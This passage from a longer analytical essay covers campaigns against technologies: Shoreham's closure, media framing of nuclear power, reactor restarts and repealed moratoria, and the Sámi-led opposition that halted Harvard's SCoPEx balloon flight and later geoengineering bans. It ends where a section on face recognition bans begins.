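### Shoreham

In the mid-1960s the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced a reactor that was to open by 1973 and cost $65 million to $75 million, according to Newsday. LILCO then enlarged the design and planned more reactors elsewhere on Long Island, which delayed the first one and attracted opponents. Residents spent years contesting the permits. In June 1979 about 15,000 people demonstrated at the site in Shoreham, and police arrested some 600 of them.

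That demonstration came two months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted. The accident frightened people and led the NRC to require a workable plan for protecting everyone within about ten miles of a reactor. Such plans normally rely on local police, buses and schools. Suffolk County, where Shoreham lies, had cooperated with LILCO on emergency planning for years, but then commissioned its own study of whether an evacuation could work. Water surrounds Long Island on three sides, and the roads west lead into New York City. In February 1983 the county legislature voted 15 to 1 that residents could not evacuate safely and that the county would therefore adopt no plan.

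Suffolk's objection was openly about safety, the one subject the Supreme Court was about to confirm as federal. But the county had only declined to do something the company needed, which was much harder for a court to overturn than a regulation. Governor Mario Cuomo backed the county.

LILCO wrote a plan that used its own employees and claimed that federal law overrode any state law that prohibited the plan. State courts held that a private company had no authority to do the work of the police. When federal agencies scheduled a test of the plan for February 1986, the county made it a crime to take part without its permission, and a federal judge blocked the measure. John Roberts, then a young White House lawyer and now Chief Justice of the United States, summarised the county's refusal for the White House in *Shoreham Nuclear Plant* (Roberts, 1986).

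The delay gave other people time to turn against LILCO. In September 1985 a hurricane left parts of eastern Long Island without power for up to two weeks, and customers, who already paid some of the highest rates in the country, were furious. In December 1988 a federal jury found that LILCO had misled state regulators about Shoreham to get rate increases. The judge set the verdict aside, and the company settled.

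The coalition worked because it combined neighbours who feared an accident, county politicians who controlled the emergency services, and electricity customers who thought LILCO had cheated them. Many of these customers had no strong opinion about nuclear power. Some nearby residents disagreed with the coalition. Long Island Press quotes Stephen Musolino, a health physicist, who said he was happy to live next to the plant.

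In May 1988 Cuomo and LILCO agreed that the state would buy the $5.3 billion plant for one dollar and that LILCO could raise its rates by 5 per cent a year for at least three years and possibly for seven more (Los Angeles Times, 1988). The state legislature did not approve the deal, and the two sides signed a revised one in February 1989. About six weeks later the NRC granted Shoreham a full operating licence, which LILCO had promised not to use. Richard Kessel, a consumer advocate who opposed the plant, told the Long Island Press that Shoreham would have opened without the deal. The county's refusal had delayed the plant for years and made LILCO willing to sell, but it had not stopped the NRC from licensing the plant.

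Shoreham cost $5.6 billion to build and $965 million to close and decommission, according to LILCO figures repeated in a New York State Comptroller audit. Customers paid most of it. The Long Island Press (2011) reported that Suffolk residents were still paying an extra 2.5 per cent on their bills because the county had overtaxed the plant.

LILCO had already spent the $5.6 billion and would have wanted it back from its customers whether or not Shoreham closed, so the whole sum, which people often cite as the cost of closing the plant, overstates that cost. Because of the closure, customers lost the electricity from an 809-megawatt reactor, which mostly oil and gas had to replace, and had to pay for dismantling a plant that had barely run. Years of delay had also increased the original bill, because LILCO was paying interest on borrowed billions while Shoreham earned nothing, and the campaign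 was probably responsible for a good part of that increase. Whatever they gained in safety, customers paid for the plant that their anger had helped to close.

### Nuclear power in the news

*Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), by Gamson and Andre Modigliani, is the best-known study of how Americans argued about reactors. They examined television news, news magazines, cartoons and opinion columns from 1945 to the period after Chernobyl, and sorted what they found into "packages", each made up of a frame and the slogans, images and examples that bring it to mind.

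For about two decades, "progress" was almost the only framing of nuclear power. It presented the technology as the peaceful use of a terrible discovery and as the next stage of economic growth. When a reactor near Detroit partly melted in October 1966, the national press hardly covered the accident because journalists had no other framing to fit it into.

Rival framings of nuclear power appeared in the 1970s. "Energy independence" supported it as a way to escape foreign oil. "Soft paths" rejected it as part of a wasteful way of life and favored solar power and conservation. Three others matter more for the campaigns. In "public accountability", companies put profit first, hide the dangers and answer to nobody, and the regulators who should control them are too close to them. In "runaway", people have unleashed something they don't understand and can no longer control, and the tone is more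 resignation than protest. In "not cost effective", nuclear power is an investment that turned out badly through nobody's fault in particular.

Only "public accountability" is an injustice frame in Gamson's sense, a frame in which someone is to blame. "Runaway" is a risk frame in which no one is to blame, and it tends to discourage people, much as talk of nuclear war had discouraged disarmament activists. No one is to blame in "not cost effective" either, although at Shoreham opponents blamed LILCO, accusing it of lying about the costs.

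Two of these packages, "public accountability" and "runaway", became the main ways of interpreting the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, according to the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet's summary of the history in Big Think's *Going Nuclear*. *Time* put an ominous picture of the plant on its cover under the headline "Nuclear Nightmare". Reporters then looked for construction flaws and bad management at other plants, and Chernobyl strengthened the same interpretations in 1986. Supporters of nuclear power gained attention for new arguments only in the 2000s, when they presented reactors as a source of energy independence and later of low-carbon electricity.

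The accidents of 1966 and 1979 were both partial meltdowns that released little radiation. Three Mile Island was more serious, and the country waited for days to learn how it would end, which explains some of the difference in coverage. But by 1979 campaigners had also spent several years telling journalists that the industry was careless and secretive, and the company at Three Mile Island behaved much as they had described. A trigger event seems to help a campaign most when the campaign's account of the problem is already familiar. Gamson and Modigliani avoided claiming that the news simply changed people's minds, since readers also draw on their own experience and what they hear from friends.

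### Costs and falling demand

The American nuclear programme might well have stopped growing even without these campaigns. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, only about 13 between 1975 and 1978, and then none for roughly three decades. They later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Orders collapsed before the mass arrests at Seabrook and well before Three Mile Island.

Utilities had ordered reactors on the assumption that electricity demand would keep growing by about 7 per cent a year, as it had for decades. After the oil crisis of 1973, growth fell to less than half that rate. Interest rates also rose steeply, which made reactors more expensive because most of their costs come before they produce any electricity. Utilities cancelled many coal-fired plants in the same years, even though protesters were not occupying those sites.

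Adair (2001), in *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power*, argues that the industry's decline partly caused the protest movement, which reverses the usual account. In this account, changes in financial and energy markets hurt the industry first, and its supporters in politics and business then came to its defence. Their response showed the public who held power over energy policy, gave people a visible target and created a shared sense of injustice. Adair's main example is Seabrook. The argument fits the dates well.

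Others give the movement more credit. Tom Wellock, the NRC's historian, thinks it was a large part of the reason the planned 1,000 reactors were never built (Boston Globe, *Legacy of Seabrook nuclear protest debated*, 2017). The effects of cost and opposition are also hard to separate. Korzekwa claims that safety oversight, which he attributes largely to public outcry, made American reactors ten times as expensive to build. He draws on work by the engineer Peter Lang, in which construction costs fell until about 1970, as is usual for a new technology, and then rose, much more steeply in the United States than in France.

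The factor of ten is hard to accept as a measure of protest's effect, though, because costs started rising years before there was a mass movement. Local groups and their lawyers did have some influence by then. In 1971, for instance, opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland won a ruling that forced regulators to review the environmental effects of every reactor. But utilities were also building much larger reactors than anyone had tested, often starting before the design was complete. They could usually charge customers for cost overruns, so they had little reason to be careful.

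AIER (2026), a paper from the free-market American Institute for Economic Research, notes that subsidies passed in 2005 led companies to start building four reactors. They abandoned two, in South Carolina, and finished the other two, in Georgia, years late and far over budget. None of the four met protests like those at Seabrook. The lost learning that Korzekwa describes may explain some of the overruns, since the industry had built so little for thirty years.

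Cost seems enough to explain why utilities stopped ordering new reactors, but it explains less well what happened to the reactors they had already started. Shoreham was finished and licensed, and it would have run if the county and the state had wanted it to. At Seabrook, the ban on charging customers in advance helped bankrupt the company. California's law mattered less at the time because few utilities wanted to build there after the mid-1970s, but a law of that kind remains in force when demand returns.

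### Reactor restarts and repealed moratoria

Several states removed their restrictions before AI had much effect on electricity demand. From 1983, Wisconsin allowed a new plant only if a federal waste store existed and the plant would not burden electricity customers. It repealed both conditions in 2016. Zukas (2018), in *No conflict, no coverage*, analysed 451 newspaper stories from the months around the repeal. Politicians were the main source in more than half of them, and environmental groups were the main source in about 3 per cent of those published before the bill passed. Twenty-five organisations registered in support of the bill and lobbied legislators for 178 hours, while the five that opposed it lobbied for six hours.

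The bill's supporters used the "progress" frame and presented the old conditions as a ban on even discussing nuclear power. A lawyer for Clean Wisconsin replied that the law had only imposed sensible conditions. An editor at the *Wisconsin State Journal* told Zukas that the paper had put few resources into the story because no nuclear plant nearby affected its readers. An editor at the *La Crosse Tribune*, which did pay the issue some attention, said that lifting the ban did not mean anybody would build a reactor. Wisconsin's restriction had lasted 33 years, but by the end it had few organised defenders.

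Electricity demand is now rising quickly again, and data centres for AI are one of the main reasons. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Its owner, Constellation, planned to restart it in 2027. In October 2025 Google made a similar agreement for Duane Arnold, a plant in Iowa that closed in 2020. AI had less to do with the restart of Palisades in Michigan, which relied on a large federal loan and contracts with rural electricity cooperatives. In August 2025 the NRC cleared that plant to receive fuel again. The companies restarting these plants found customers before spending most of the money, whereas utilities in the 1970s had too few customers for the reactors they had ordered.

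State politicians have responded to the same demand. In January 2026 Illinois lifted what remained of its moratorium on new reactors. In April New Jersey ended a block from the 1970s that, like California's, had required a permanent federal waste site. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site in 1987, but political opposition kept it from opening. New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, called the requirement "an outdated standard that cannot be met", according to WHYY's *New Jersey lifts de-facto moratorium on new nuclear facilities*. She mainly cited the cost of electricity. Fox 5 New York's *NJ lifts 50-year block on new nuclear power plants* reports that energy prices in the state had risen by nearly 78 per cent since 2016.

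Sherrill is a Democrat, and *Democratic governors turn to nuclear power as response to energy crunch* (Tomich, 2026) describes the same shift in other states that her party governs, where federal money for renewable energy is also running out. In July she signed a second law, to procure at least 1,100 megawatts of new nuclear capacity, about one large reactor (World Nuclear News, *New Jersey launches procurement process for new nuclear*, 2026). Both houses had passed it unanimously. Under this law customers pay nothing until a plant is supplying electricity and are not responsible for cost overruns (WBJB, *Governor Sherrill Signs Legislation Launching Procurement Process for New Nuclear Energy*, 2026). New Hampshire's voters wanted similar protection in 1978. Concern about bills still shapes New Jersey's nuclear policy, though the objection about waste has been dropped. It is not yet clear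 whether any company will build on those terms.

California's 1976 law is still in force. On 30 September 2026, the New England governors met in Lowell, Massachusetts, to promote nuclear power, and protesters gathered outside under the Clamshell Alliance's name. Stanley Heller's commentary *Governors take a nuclear wrong turn* (2026), republished by Beyond Nuclear International from the CT Mirror, argues that the climate is the real emergency and dismisses the claim that more electricity is needed for AI.

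## Solar geoengineering experiments and bans

Most opponents of nuclear power and GM crops organised when companies were already selling reactors and seed. Campaigns against solar geoengineering began before there was a product to sell. The field consisted of computer models, laboratory work and a few plans for small outdoor tests, so campaigners mostly opposed research, usually at universities.

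The best-studied method, stratospheric aerosol injection, imitates volcanoes. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the dry, stable layer of air that begins roughly 10 to 18 km up. The gas turned into droplets of sulphuric acid, which scattered some sunlight back into space, and the following year the world was about half a degree Celsius cooler. Rain would have washed the droplets out of the lower atmosphere within days, but in the stratosphere they last for a year or two. Stratospheric aerosol injection would probably use aircraft to deliver fresh particles every year. The carbon dioxide would stay in the air and keep acidifying the oceans. If the deliveries suddenly stopped, the warming the particles had masked would return quickly, which researchers call termination shock. The particles might also change rainfall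 patterns and damage the ozone layer.

### Water through a hose

In 2011 a publicly funded British project called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) planned the first well-known outdoor test. It would have released only water, pumped up a one-kilometre hose to a tethered balloon at a disused airfield in Norfolk, so that engineers could see how the hose behaved in the wind. The ETC Group, which had coined the name "Terminator" seed when it was called RAFI, organised a letter from more than 50 organisations asking the British government to cancel the test.

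That September the research council funding SPICE followed its advisory panel's recommendation and postponed the test so that the team could consult more people. The letter's influence on the decision is therefore unclear. In May 2012 the project's leader, the volcanologist Matthew Watson, cancelled the test. He cited the lack of rules for such experiments and a conflict over a patent application that two people connected with the project had filed for a similar delivery system. The application made it look as though someone might profit from a technology that the team said it was only investigating. The laboratory and modelling work continued.

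### A balloon flight without particles

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was more ambitious. Its leaders, Frank Keutsch and David Keith, wanted to send a balloon about 20 km up and release a small amount of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk. They would then fly instruments back through the plume to measure how the particles spread, reflected light and reacted with the surrounding air. Bill Gates partly funded the project through a Harvard research programme, according to The Harvard Crimson.

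The first flight, planned for June 2021, would test the balloon and its equipment and carry no particles. It would launch from the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation's site near Kiruna, in northern Sweden. Kiruna is in Sápmi, the homeland of the Sámi, an Indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and north-western Russia, some of whom herd reindeer.

Nobody from the project consulted the Sámi. Dunleavy (2021) reports in *An Indigenous Group's Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice*, for Inside Climate News, that the researchers and their advisory committee had planned to invite public comment only once they reached the tests that would release particles. Keutsch told her that the balloon test would have no more physical impact than any other balloon flight. He said that even the later release would emit no more particles than a Boeing 747 does in under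 a minute.

A coalition against geoengineering already existed. In 2010, at a climate conference in Bolivia, the ETC Group had launched a campaign called Hands Off Mother Earth, whose founding members included Friends of the Earth and the US-based Indigenous Environmental Network. Oksanen (2023) notes in *Dimming the midnight sun*, the most detailed study of the Kiruna dispute, that Indigenous organisations made up only a small part of the campaign's declared membership. The Saami Council, which represents Sámi organisations in the four countries where Sámi live, had never taken part in the geoengineering debate.

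On 8 February 2021 eleven organisations, including the ETC Group, Greenpeace Sweden and the Indigenous Environmental Network, wrote to three Swedish ministers. Their letter, reproduced in Geoengineering Monitor's *Letter to the Swedish Government on Planned SCoPEx Test Flight* (2021), asked the government to oppose both the test flight and geoengineering in general. The signatories feared that the research would make the technology seem normal, and that oil companies and others would use it as an excuse to keep emitting, though they conceded that the research itself was not the real danger. They also saw no sincere attempt to obtain the "free, prior and informed consent" that the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples calls for.

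No Sámi organisation signed this letter. Åsa Larsson Blind, the Saami Council's vice-president, said in C2G's *Why did the Saami Council oppose Harvard's SCoPEx experiment* (2022) that the council heard about the flight in an email from Indigenous allies abroad. At a public webinar in June 2021, she said the news came from the ETC Group and Tom Goldtooth, director of the Indigenous Environmental Network. The existing coalition had thus found the organisation whose objection would count for most at Kiruna and told it about the flight, which Harvard had not done.

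### The two letters

The council's president, Christina Henriksen, signed the letter *SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation in Kiruna* (24 February 2021) with the leaders of the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation, Friends of the Earth Sweden and Greenpeace Sweden. They told the advisory committee that there were "no acceptable reasons for allowing the SCoPEx project" to take place in Sweden or anywhere else. They found it remarkable that Harvard had made an agreement with the space corporation without having "entered into any dialogue" with Swedish authorities, researchers, civil society or the Sámi. They added that Harvard had picked the committee that was to judge the experiment, and that nearly all its members were American.

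The letter combined explicit opposition with an injustice frame, but the two fit together awkwardly. If nothing could justify the experiment, asking the Sámi first would not have made it acceptable. The signatories ended by saying that research on the technology must not advance without "full, global consensus on its acceptability", a condition that hardly any technology could meet. Oksanen thinks the council may have gone too far here, because governments that see it as opposed to geoengineering in all circumstances could later exclude it from talks on how to regulate the technology.

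The council opposed the test because it was part of developing a technology that the council considered disrespectful to nature and a distraction from cutting emissions. Larsson Blind told C2G that she knew of no way the test would have harmed the local environment, and that such harm "was not the reason" for the council's opposition. She also said that the council did not oppose research in general.

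The letter also answered an argument the SCoPEx team had made in its comments on the committee's draft plan for public engagement. The team had written that no single research project should have to settle whether using solar geoengineering would be ethical, whether anyone could govern it, or whether research would lead to deployment. It argued that other fields did not face this requirement, and that research would have to halt if solar geoengineering did. The signatories replied that these questions had to come first because the technology was unlike any other.

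This was the main disagreement, and it had little to do with the balloon itself. The team was right that hardly any experiment could pass such a test. But the flight was meant to prepare for a release of particles, and that release was meant to inform a possible use on the whole planet, so it was reasonable for opponents to judge the flight by what it might lead to.

At the end of March the space corporation announced that it and Harvard had jointly decided against a flight that year. According to the petition page *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard*, the flight was at first postponed to 2022. Geoengineering Monitor's *Support Indigenous Peoples calling for Harvard* reports that the advisory committee then planned what it called "listening-based engagement activities" in Sweden. The committee also contacted the Saami Council, which did not want to discuss the terms of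 a future flight. Dunleavy reports that the council wanted to discuss whether geoengineering was a sensible idea at all.

On 4 June 2021 the council published a second letter, *Indigenous Peoples call on Harvard to shut down the SCoPEx project*. Dunleavy counts 35 other Indigenous groups among the signatories. It contained much less about the lack of consultation than the first letter. The signatories rejected development of the technology over their own lands and "in any ecosystems anywhere". They objected to research funded by billionaires and controlled by a small group of experts in rich countries.

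They also cited a 2010 decision under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, which campaigners call a de facto moratorium on geoengineering. The decision is not legally binding and exempts small scientific studies in a controlled setting, but it gave the campaign something official to cite, much as the same convention's recommendation on sterile seed had done for RAFI.

### Why Harvard and the space corporation gave way

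The Swedish Space Corporation could block Harvard's balloon flight and had little to gain from it, since it earned its money from satellites and research rockets. The Swedish state owned the company, and the campaigners had copied ministers on their letters. The company also had good reason to stay on reasonable terms with the Sámi, because its rockets come down on land where they graze their reindeer. British supermarkets had been in a similar position with GM soya.

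Harvard's concern for its reputation made it hard to proceed. Keith later said that "if it is Harvard against indigenous peoples, we can't proceed", and Oksanen quotes this as evidence that the council had gained something close to a veto. Indigenous peoples have sought such a veto over mines and pipelines for decades and have seldom got it. A mining company may put up with bad publicity because it expects to earn money from a site, but a university that wants to show it can do controversial research responsibly has much more to lose.

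The researchers also lacked strong support from other scientists. Korzekwa argues that climate scientists did as much as activists to hold back the field. Most of them treated the subject as taboo until the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen published an article on it in 2006, and only a minority favoured research afterwards. Campaigners would presumably have had a harder time if the main scientific bodies had called for experiments.

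### What held the coalition together

The Sámi and environmental organisations are not natural allies. Environmentalists have supported wind farms on land where the Sámi herd reindeer. They have also supported protecting the wolves and lynx that eat the reindeer. Greenpeace's campaign against sealing in the 1970s and 1980s helped bring about a European ban on seal pelts that cost the Inuit much of their income.

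Oksanen uses a theory by the political philosophers Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe to explain the alliance. They argue that groups with different interests can come to see themselves as one side if they share a few central ideas and a common opponent. Their differences remain but matter less while the opponent is there. Oksanen examined the open letters and an 80-minute webinar from June 2021, in which Larsson Blind and Goldtooth appeared with Greta Thunberg, Vandana Shiva and the writers Naomi Klein and Bill McKibben.

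The speakers repeatedly contrasted people who respected Mother Earth and wanted to cut emissions and protect ecosystems with people who believed they could master nature, a belief the speakers blamed for the climate crisis. This contrast left out wind farms and wolves. A reindeer herder and a campaigner against fossil fuels could therefore object to the same balloon for reasons that sounded alike.

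Klein called the opponent the "geo clique", meaning a few scientists and their rich backers. She pointed out that Keith had founded a company to capture carbon dioxide from the air, with early money from Gates and from an investor in Canadian oil sands. This tactic fits Gamson's account, since it turned worry about a risky idea into anger at identifiable people. However, the company worked on a different technology, and its links to the oil industry are not evidence about who wanted SCoPEx or why.

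Oksanen blames the researchers for much of this. By planning a flight over Sámi land without asking, they gave the existing coalition an example of the arrogance it complained of, and brought in an organisation with influence among Indigenous peoples worldwide. Oksanen also suspects that they avoided consultation in the hope that the Sámi would not notice, but the evidence for this is thin. It includes the advisory committee's commitment to consult Indigenous leaders, though Oksanen acknowledges in a footnote that the committee probably added this wording after the Saami Council complained. Dunleavy's account, that the team meant to consult people later, seems at least as likely.

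The study also covers only the campaigners, so it identifies the ideas they shared but cannot show that those ideas influenced the space corporation.

### A test that had consent

Oksanen contrasts Kiruna with a 2020 test at Australia's Great Barrier Reef. Researchers there sprayed fine droplets of seawater into the air to see whether this would brighten clouds, which might shade the coral and protect it from heat. They first obtained the consent of the Manduburra, the traditional owners of the area, and an observer from the group took part. The observer said the Manduburra liked the method because it "uses no chemicals and relies on natural processes".

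The ETC Group still called the test risky, accused the researchers of violating the 2010 moratorium and did not mention that the Manduburra had agreed to it. Oksanen concludes that consent seems to matter to the ETC Group only when Indigenous peoples share its opinion, and warns Indigenous peoples that environmental partners have their own agendas. That criticism of the ETC Group is fair, but it shouldn't be extended to the Saami Council, which openly stated its own reasons for opposing SCoPEx.

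Larsson Blind's account suggests that the Sámi Council would have refused SCoPEx even if Harvard had asked first. The Australian researchers offered the Manduburra possible help for their own reef, with a method that uses seawater and acts locally, whereas SCoPEx offered the Sámi nothing in particular and served a technology that would affect the whole planet. Harvard might still have avoided the charge of secrecy by consulting early, and the team would have known to look for another site before it had a launch date.

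It is also not always clear who can give consent. In 2012 a businessman dumped iron into the ocean off western Canada to make plankton grow, with the approval of one Haida community's council. The other Haida council had not approved it, and many Haida people rejected it. The problem is much larger for a technology that changes the climate everywhere. The Arctic Institute's *Sámi Council Resistance to SCoPEX Highlights the Complex Questions Surrounding Geoengineering* (2021) asks whether consent should mean merely informing people or giving them part of the decision, and favours a higher standard than governments have usually applied.

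C2G's interviewer asked Larsson Blind how the Sámi's right to refuse should be weighed against the needs of people in tropical countries. She answered that everyone concerned must have a voice in global forums, and that the Sámi had spoken up as one people among others and did not claim to be more affected. Her answer leaves open what should happen when those people disagree. Indian cotton growers could show that they disagreed with the activists who spoke for them by planting GM seed, but people who might be safer in a cooler world have no comparable way to show disagreement because solar geoengineering isn't available for them to use.

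### The end of SCoPEx

In March 2024 Harvard announced that Keutsch was "no longer pursuing the experiment", as Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* reported. The project had never made a flight, which the article attributes to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents. Keutsch gave MIT Technology Review a more muted explanation, saying he felt it was time to pursue other research on solar geoengineering. Keith had moved to the University of Chicago in 2023.

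The Saami Council had claimed victory much earlier, saying in its *Annual Report 2021* that it and its partners had stopped the project. The Indigenous Environmental Network's *Indigenous Peoples Celebrate End of Harvard's Geoengineering Experiment SCoPEx* lists several wins going back to 2017, including the end of an earlier plan to fly in the American south-west. This last claim is the weakest, because although Goldtooth says Indigenous objections ended the plan, press reports in 2020 attributed the move to Sweden partly to the pandemic.

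The evidence that the campaign stopped the Kiruna experiment is strong. Harvard and the space corporation had a date, a site and an agreement, but they dropped all three within five weeks of the council's letter, and one of the project's leaders said the council's opposition made it impossible to go on. It is less certain how much the campaign contributed to the 2024 decision. The campaign caused the long review that followed the letter, but the project also had internal problems. In *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (Legal Planet, 2024), a committee member recalls that the researchers and the committee struggled over which of them should lead public engagement. The member also thinks research teams need as much expertise in social science as in engineering.

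In 2021 scientists outside the project disagreed about whether it was right to halt the flight. The climate scientist Ken Caldeira told Dunleavy that stopping harmless experiments set "a very dangerous precedent", and that the worst case would be a government using the technology in haste without understanding it. Jessica Hellmann, an ecologist, thought the team was wise not to push ahead against such opposition, especially from Indigenous groups, though she also said that research might put people off geoengineering by showing it to be harder than they think. Keutsch himself shared one of the council's worries, that research could weaken the incentive to cut emissions. Korzekwa puts the possible benefits of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, and the cost at a thousandth of that. Those benefits depend on the technology working as hoped, and one balloon flight would have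 provided very little evidence about whether it does.

The people who ran SCoPEx drew opposite lessons from it. In 2021, Keutsch said he should have sought collaborators earlier. In 2024, one of the lead investigators said they would be less open next time, which Legal Planet notes with concern.

In April 2024, researchers at the University of Washington began spraying sea salt particles from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how to brighten clouds. They had told the city little about the experiment beforehand, and this worked against them. Officials ordered a halt in May, and in June the city council voted unanimously against letting the work resume, although the city's own consultants had found no significant risk to health. Stopping the experiment did not require an Indigenous organisation or a large environmental coalition.

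Outdoor research has continued elsewhere. In May 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body, announced about £57 million for climate-cooling research, including several small outdoor experiments. It promised to consult local communities before each one. Britain had cancelled SPICE's test with water in 2012, and the new funding suggests that SPICE's opponents delayed outdoor research by some years but did not end it.

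### The proposal for a non-use agreement

Some academics wanted to stop the technology by treaty instead of opposing one experiment at a time. In January 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and colleagues proposed an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering. More than 60 scholars supported it at first, and several hundred later signed on. The agreement would allow computer modelling, but governments that joined would promise not to fund development of the technology, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents on it, deploy it, or support it as a policy option in international bodies.

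The case for the agreement is based more on politics than physics. Biermann and his colleagues argue that no existing institution could control the planet's temperature fairly. The countries able to build the technology would choose the temperature for everyone, and poor countries would have no effective veto. They also argue that even the prospect of a cheap fix would give polluters a reason to delay cutting emissions. This risk frame includes an injustice frame, because the harm depends on some governments imposing their choice on others.

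In 2023 more than 100 scientists, including the climatologist James Hansen, signed an open letter that supported research on solar geoengineering but did not call for deployment. They argued that governments may one day face pressure to use the technology, and will decide badly if nobody has studied it. Supporters and opponents of research both worry that a government will use the technology recklessly, but they disagree about whether research would make this less likely or more likely.

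The proposal has gained some official support. African environment ministers called in August 2023 for an international mechanism to prevent the use of solar geoengineering, and the European Parliament backed the idea of a non-use agreement that November. The African position matters for the argument about consent because supporters of research often say that hot, poor countries have the most to gain. Ministers do not necessarily speak for everyone in their countries, but they have a better claim to do so than a campaign group in Europe or North America.

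No government is yet bound by such a treaty. At the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi in February 2024, Switzerland proposed the far more modest step of convening a group of experts to assess the technology's risks and possible uses. African countries and several others wanted a text that leaned towards non-use, while the United States and Saudi Arabia were among those unwilling to accept new international oversight. When Switzerland withdrew the proposal, some opponents of geoengineering were relieved, because they thought even an official assessment would make the technology more respectable. The Saami Council had made the same argument about a balloon experiment. But the failure also benefited anyone who wanted to proceed without new international scrutiny, since it left the field with none.

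### Mexico and a start-up's balloons

In January 2023 Mexico's environment ministry announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments in the country, in response to balloon launches by an American start-up, Make Sunsets. Its founder, Luke Iseman, had released two balloons containing a little sulphur dioxide in Baja California in 2022 without asking anyone's permission. He had no instruments to check whether the gas reached the stratosphere. MIT Technology Review reported the launches that December. The ministry complained that the company had not notified the government and local communities or obtained their consent, and it cited the 2010 decision on biodiversity.

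No large protest preceded the Mexican ministry's announcement. A foreign company had experimented on Mexican territory without telling anyone, and the government readily saw this as an affront. The launches served as a trigger event even though the amount of gas was trivial. Many researchers were also furious with Iseman because he confirmed what critics had said about their field. The announcement does not appear to have led to a specific law.

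### Bans in American states

Tennessee passed the first state ban in the spring of 2024. It forbids releasing substances into the air with "the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather, or the intensity of the sunlight". Florida and Louisiana followed in June 2025, and by then legislators in more than twenty other states had introduced similar bills. Florida made violations a felony with fines of up to $100,000, required public airports to report aircraft equipped for weather modification, and set up a way for residents to report suspicious activity.

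Many supporters of these laws believed in "chemtrails", the theory that the white trails behind aircraft are chemicals secretly sprayed on the population. The trails are mostly ice crystals, which form when water vapour from the engines freezes. In 2016 Christine Shearer and colleagues surveyed 77 experts on atmospheric chemistry and pollution, and 76 had found no evidence of a secret spraying programme. Some legislators who voted for a ban did not share the theory, and said that they opposed releasing chemicals to change the weather or wanted to keep such work out of their state before it began.

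The chemtrails theory has the ingredients of a very effective injustice frame: victims who never consented, powerful culprits and apparent physical evidence that anyone can see by looking up. Real research can also seem to support it, because a university's proposal to release particles in the stratosphere seems to confirm that somebody is already doing so. The cause gained a prominent federal supporter in 2025, when Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, publicly encouraged the state bans.

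The state campaigns and the Saami Council both rejected solar geoengineering outright and complained that nobody had consulted the people who would live under it, but they had almost nothing else in common. The council and its partners wanted a rapid end to fossil fuels and thought geoengineering would delay it, whereas Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had signed a law in 2024 that removed most mentions of climate change from the state's statutes. There is little sign that the two movements worked together, and most environmental groups would have found the association embarrassing. Yandle's pairing of Baptists and bootleggers doesn't describe them, because neither side stood to make money.

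The state campaigners did better by the grades of success used for the other technologies, because a law binds everyone in the state, while the Saami Council stopped only one project. But that project was a balloon launch that Harvard had planned at Kiruna, whereas nobody is known to have been planning solar geoengineering in Tennessee. This also made the laws easy to pass, because no company, university or group of workers in the state would lose anything by them.

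Some people would lose from a ban on cloud seeding, which uses particles to draw rain or snow out of existing clouds. Utah and Idaho pay for it to increase their winter snow, so farmers and water managers there have reason to resist a ban as broad as Florida's, which covers every kind of weather modification. State bans can also do little about particles released into the stratosphere elsewhere, which winds would carry over Tennessee within weeks.

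The laws also don't cover the aircraft trails that many of their supporters most wanted to stop. An airliner's trail isn't meant to change the weather, so it doesn't break Tennessee's law. People who believe in chemtrails will keep seeing trails and may well conclude that the state isn't enforcing its ban.

### Companies without a university's reputation

Make Sunsets moved its launches to the United States after Mexico's announcement. It sells "cooling credits", each paying for a gram of sulphur dioxide, and tells customers that a gram offsets the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. The quantities it releases are far too small to affect the climate. In April 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency demanded to know where the company got the gas and where it released it.

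Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company founded in 2023, is developing its own reflective particle, which it wants to patent, and the equipment to spread and track it. In October 2025 it announced it had raised $60 million from investors, more than SCoPEx had. The company said it planned its first tests at altitude for 2026 and would not deploy anything unless governments asked it to.

SPICE ended partly because of one patent application, whereas Stardust's investors are paying for patents. The arguments that worked against Harvard are less effective against Stardust, which has no students, no public advisory committee and no need for a Swedish launch site. The campaign against SCoPEx may have helped push the work out of universities, where anyone could read the plans, and into private companies, as critics of the campaign can argue. But Stardust's founders might have started their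 company whatever happened at Kiruna, and a successful Harvard flight could just as easily have attracted investors.

Stardust still needs somebody's permission, because its only plausible customers are governments. Nobody else would pay to cool the whole planet or could defend the decision to other countries. Several governments whose countries would be affected have already said they want a ban.

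## Face recognition in American cities

American police forces were already using face recognition when the campaign against it began. Face recognition became one of the first uses of AI that elected officials banned after public pressure.

Face recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers for other photographs. If two faces are similar enough to pass a chosen cutoff, the software reports a match. A phone compares the user's face with one stored image. Police usually compare a picture of a suspect with a large collection, such as mugshots, and look through the most similar faces.

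Campaigners mainly complained that the software misidentifies Black people, who may then face arrest for somebody else's crime, and that it gives the state too much power to track everyone. Both complaints are injustice frames because they blame police forces and the companies that supply them. Better software could in principle stop the misidentification, but it would also make tracking people easier.

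### Gender Shades

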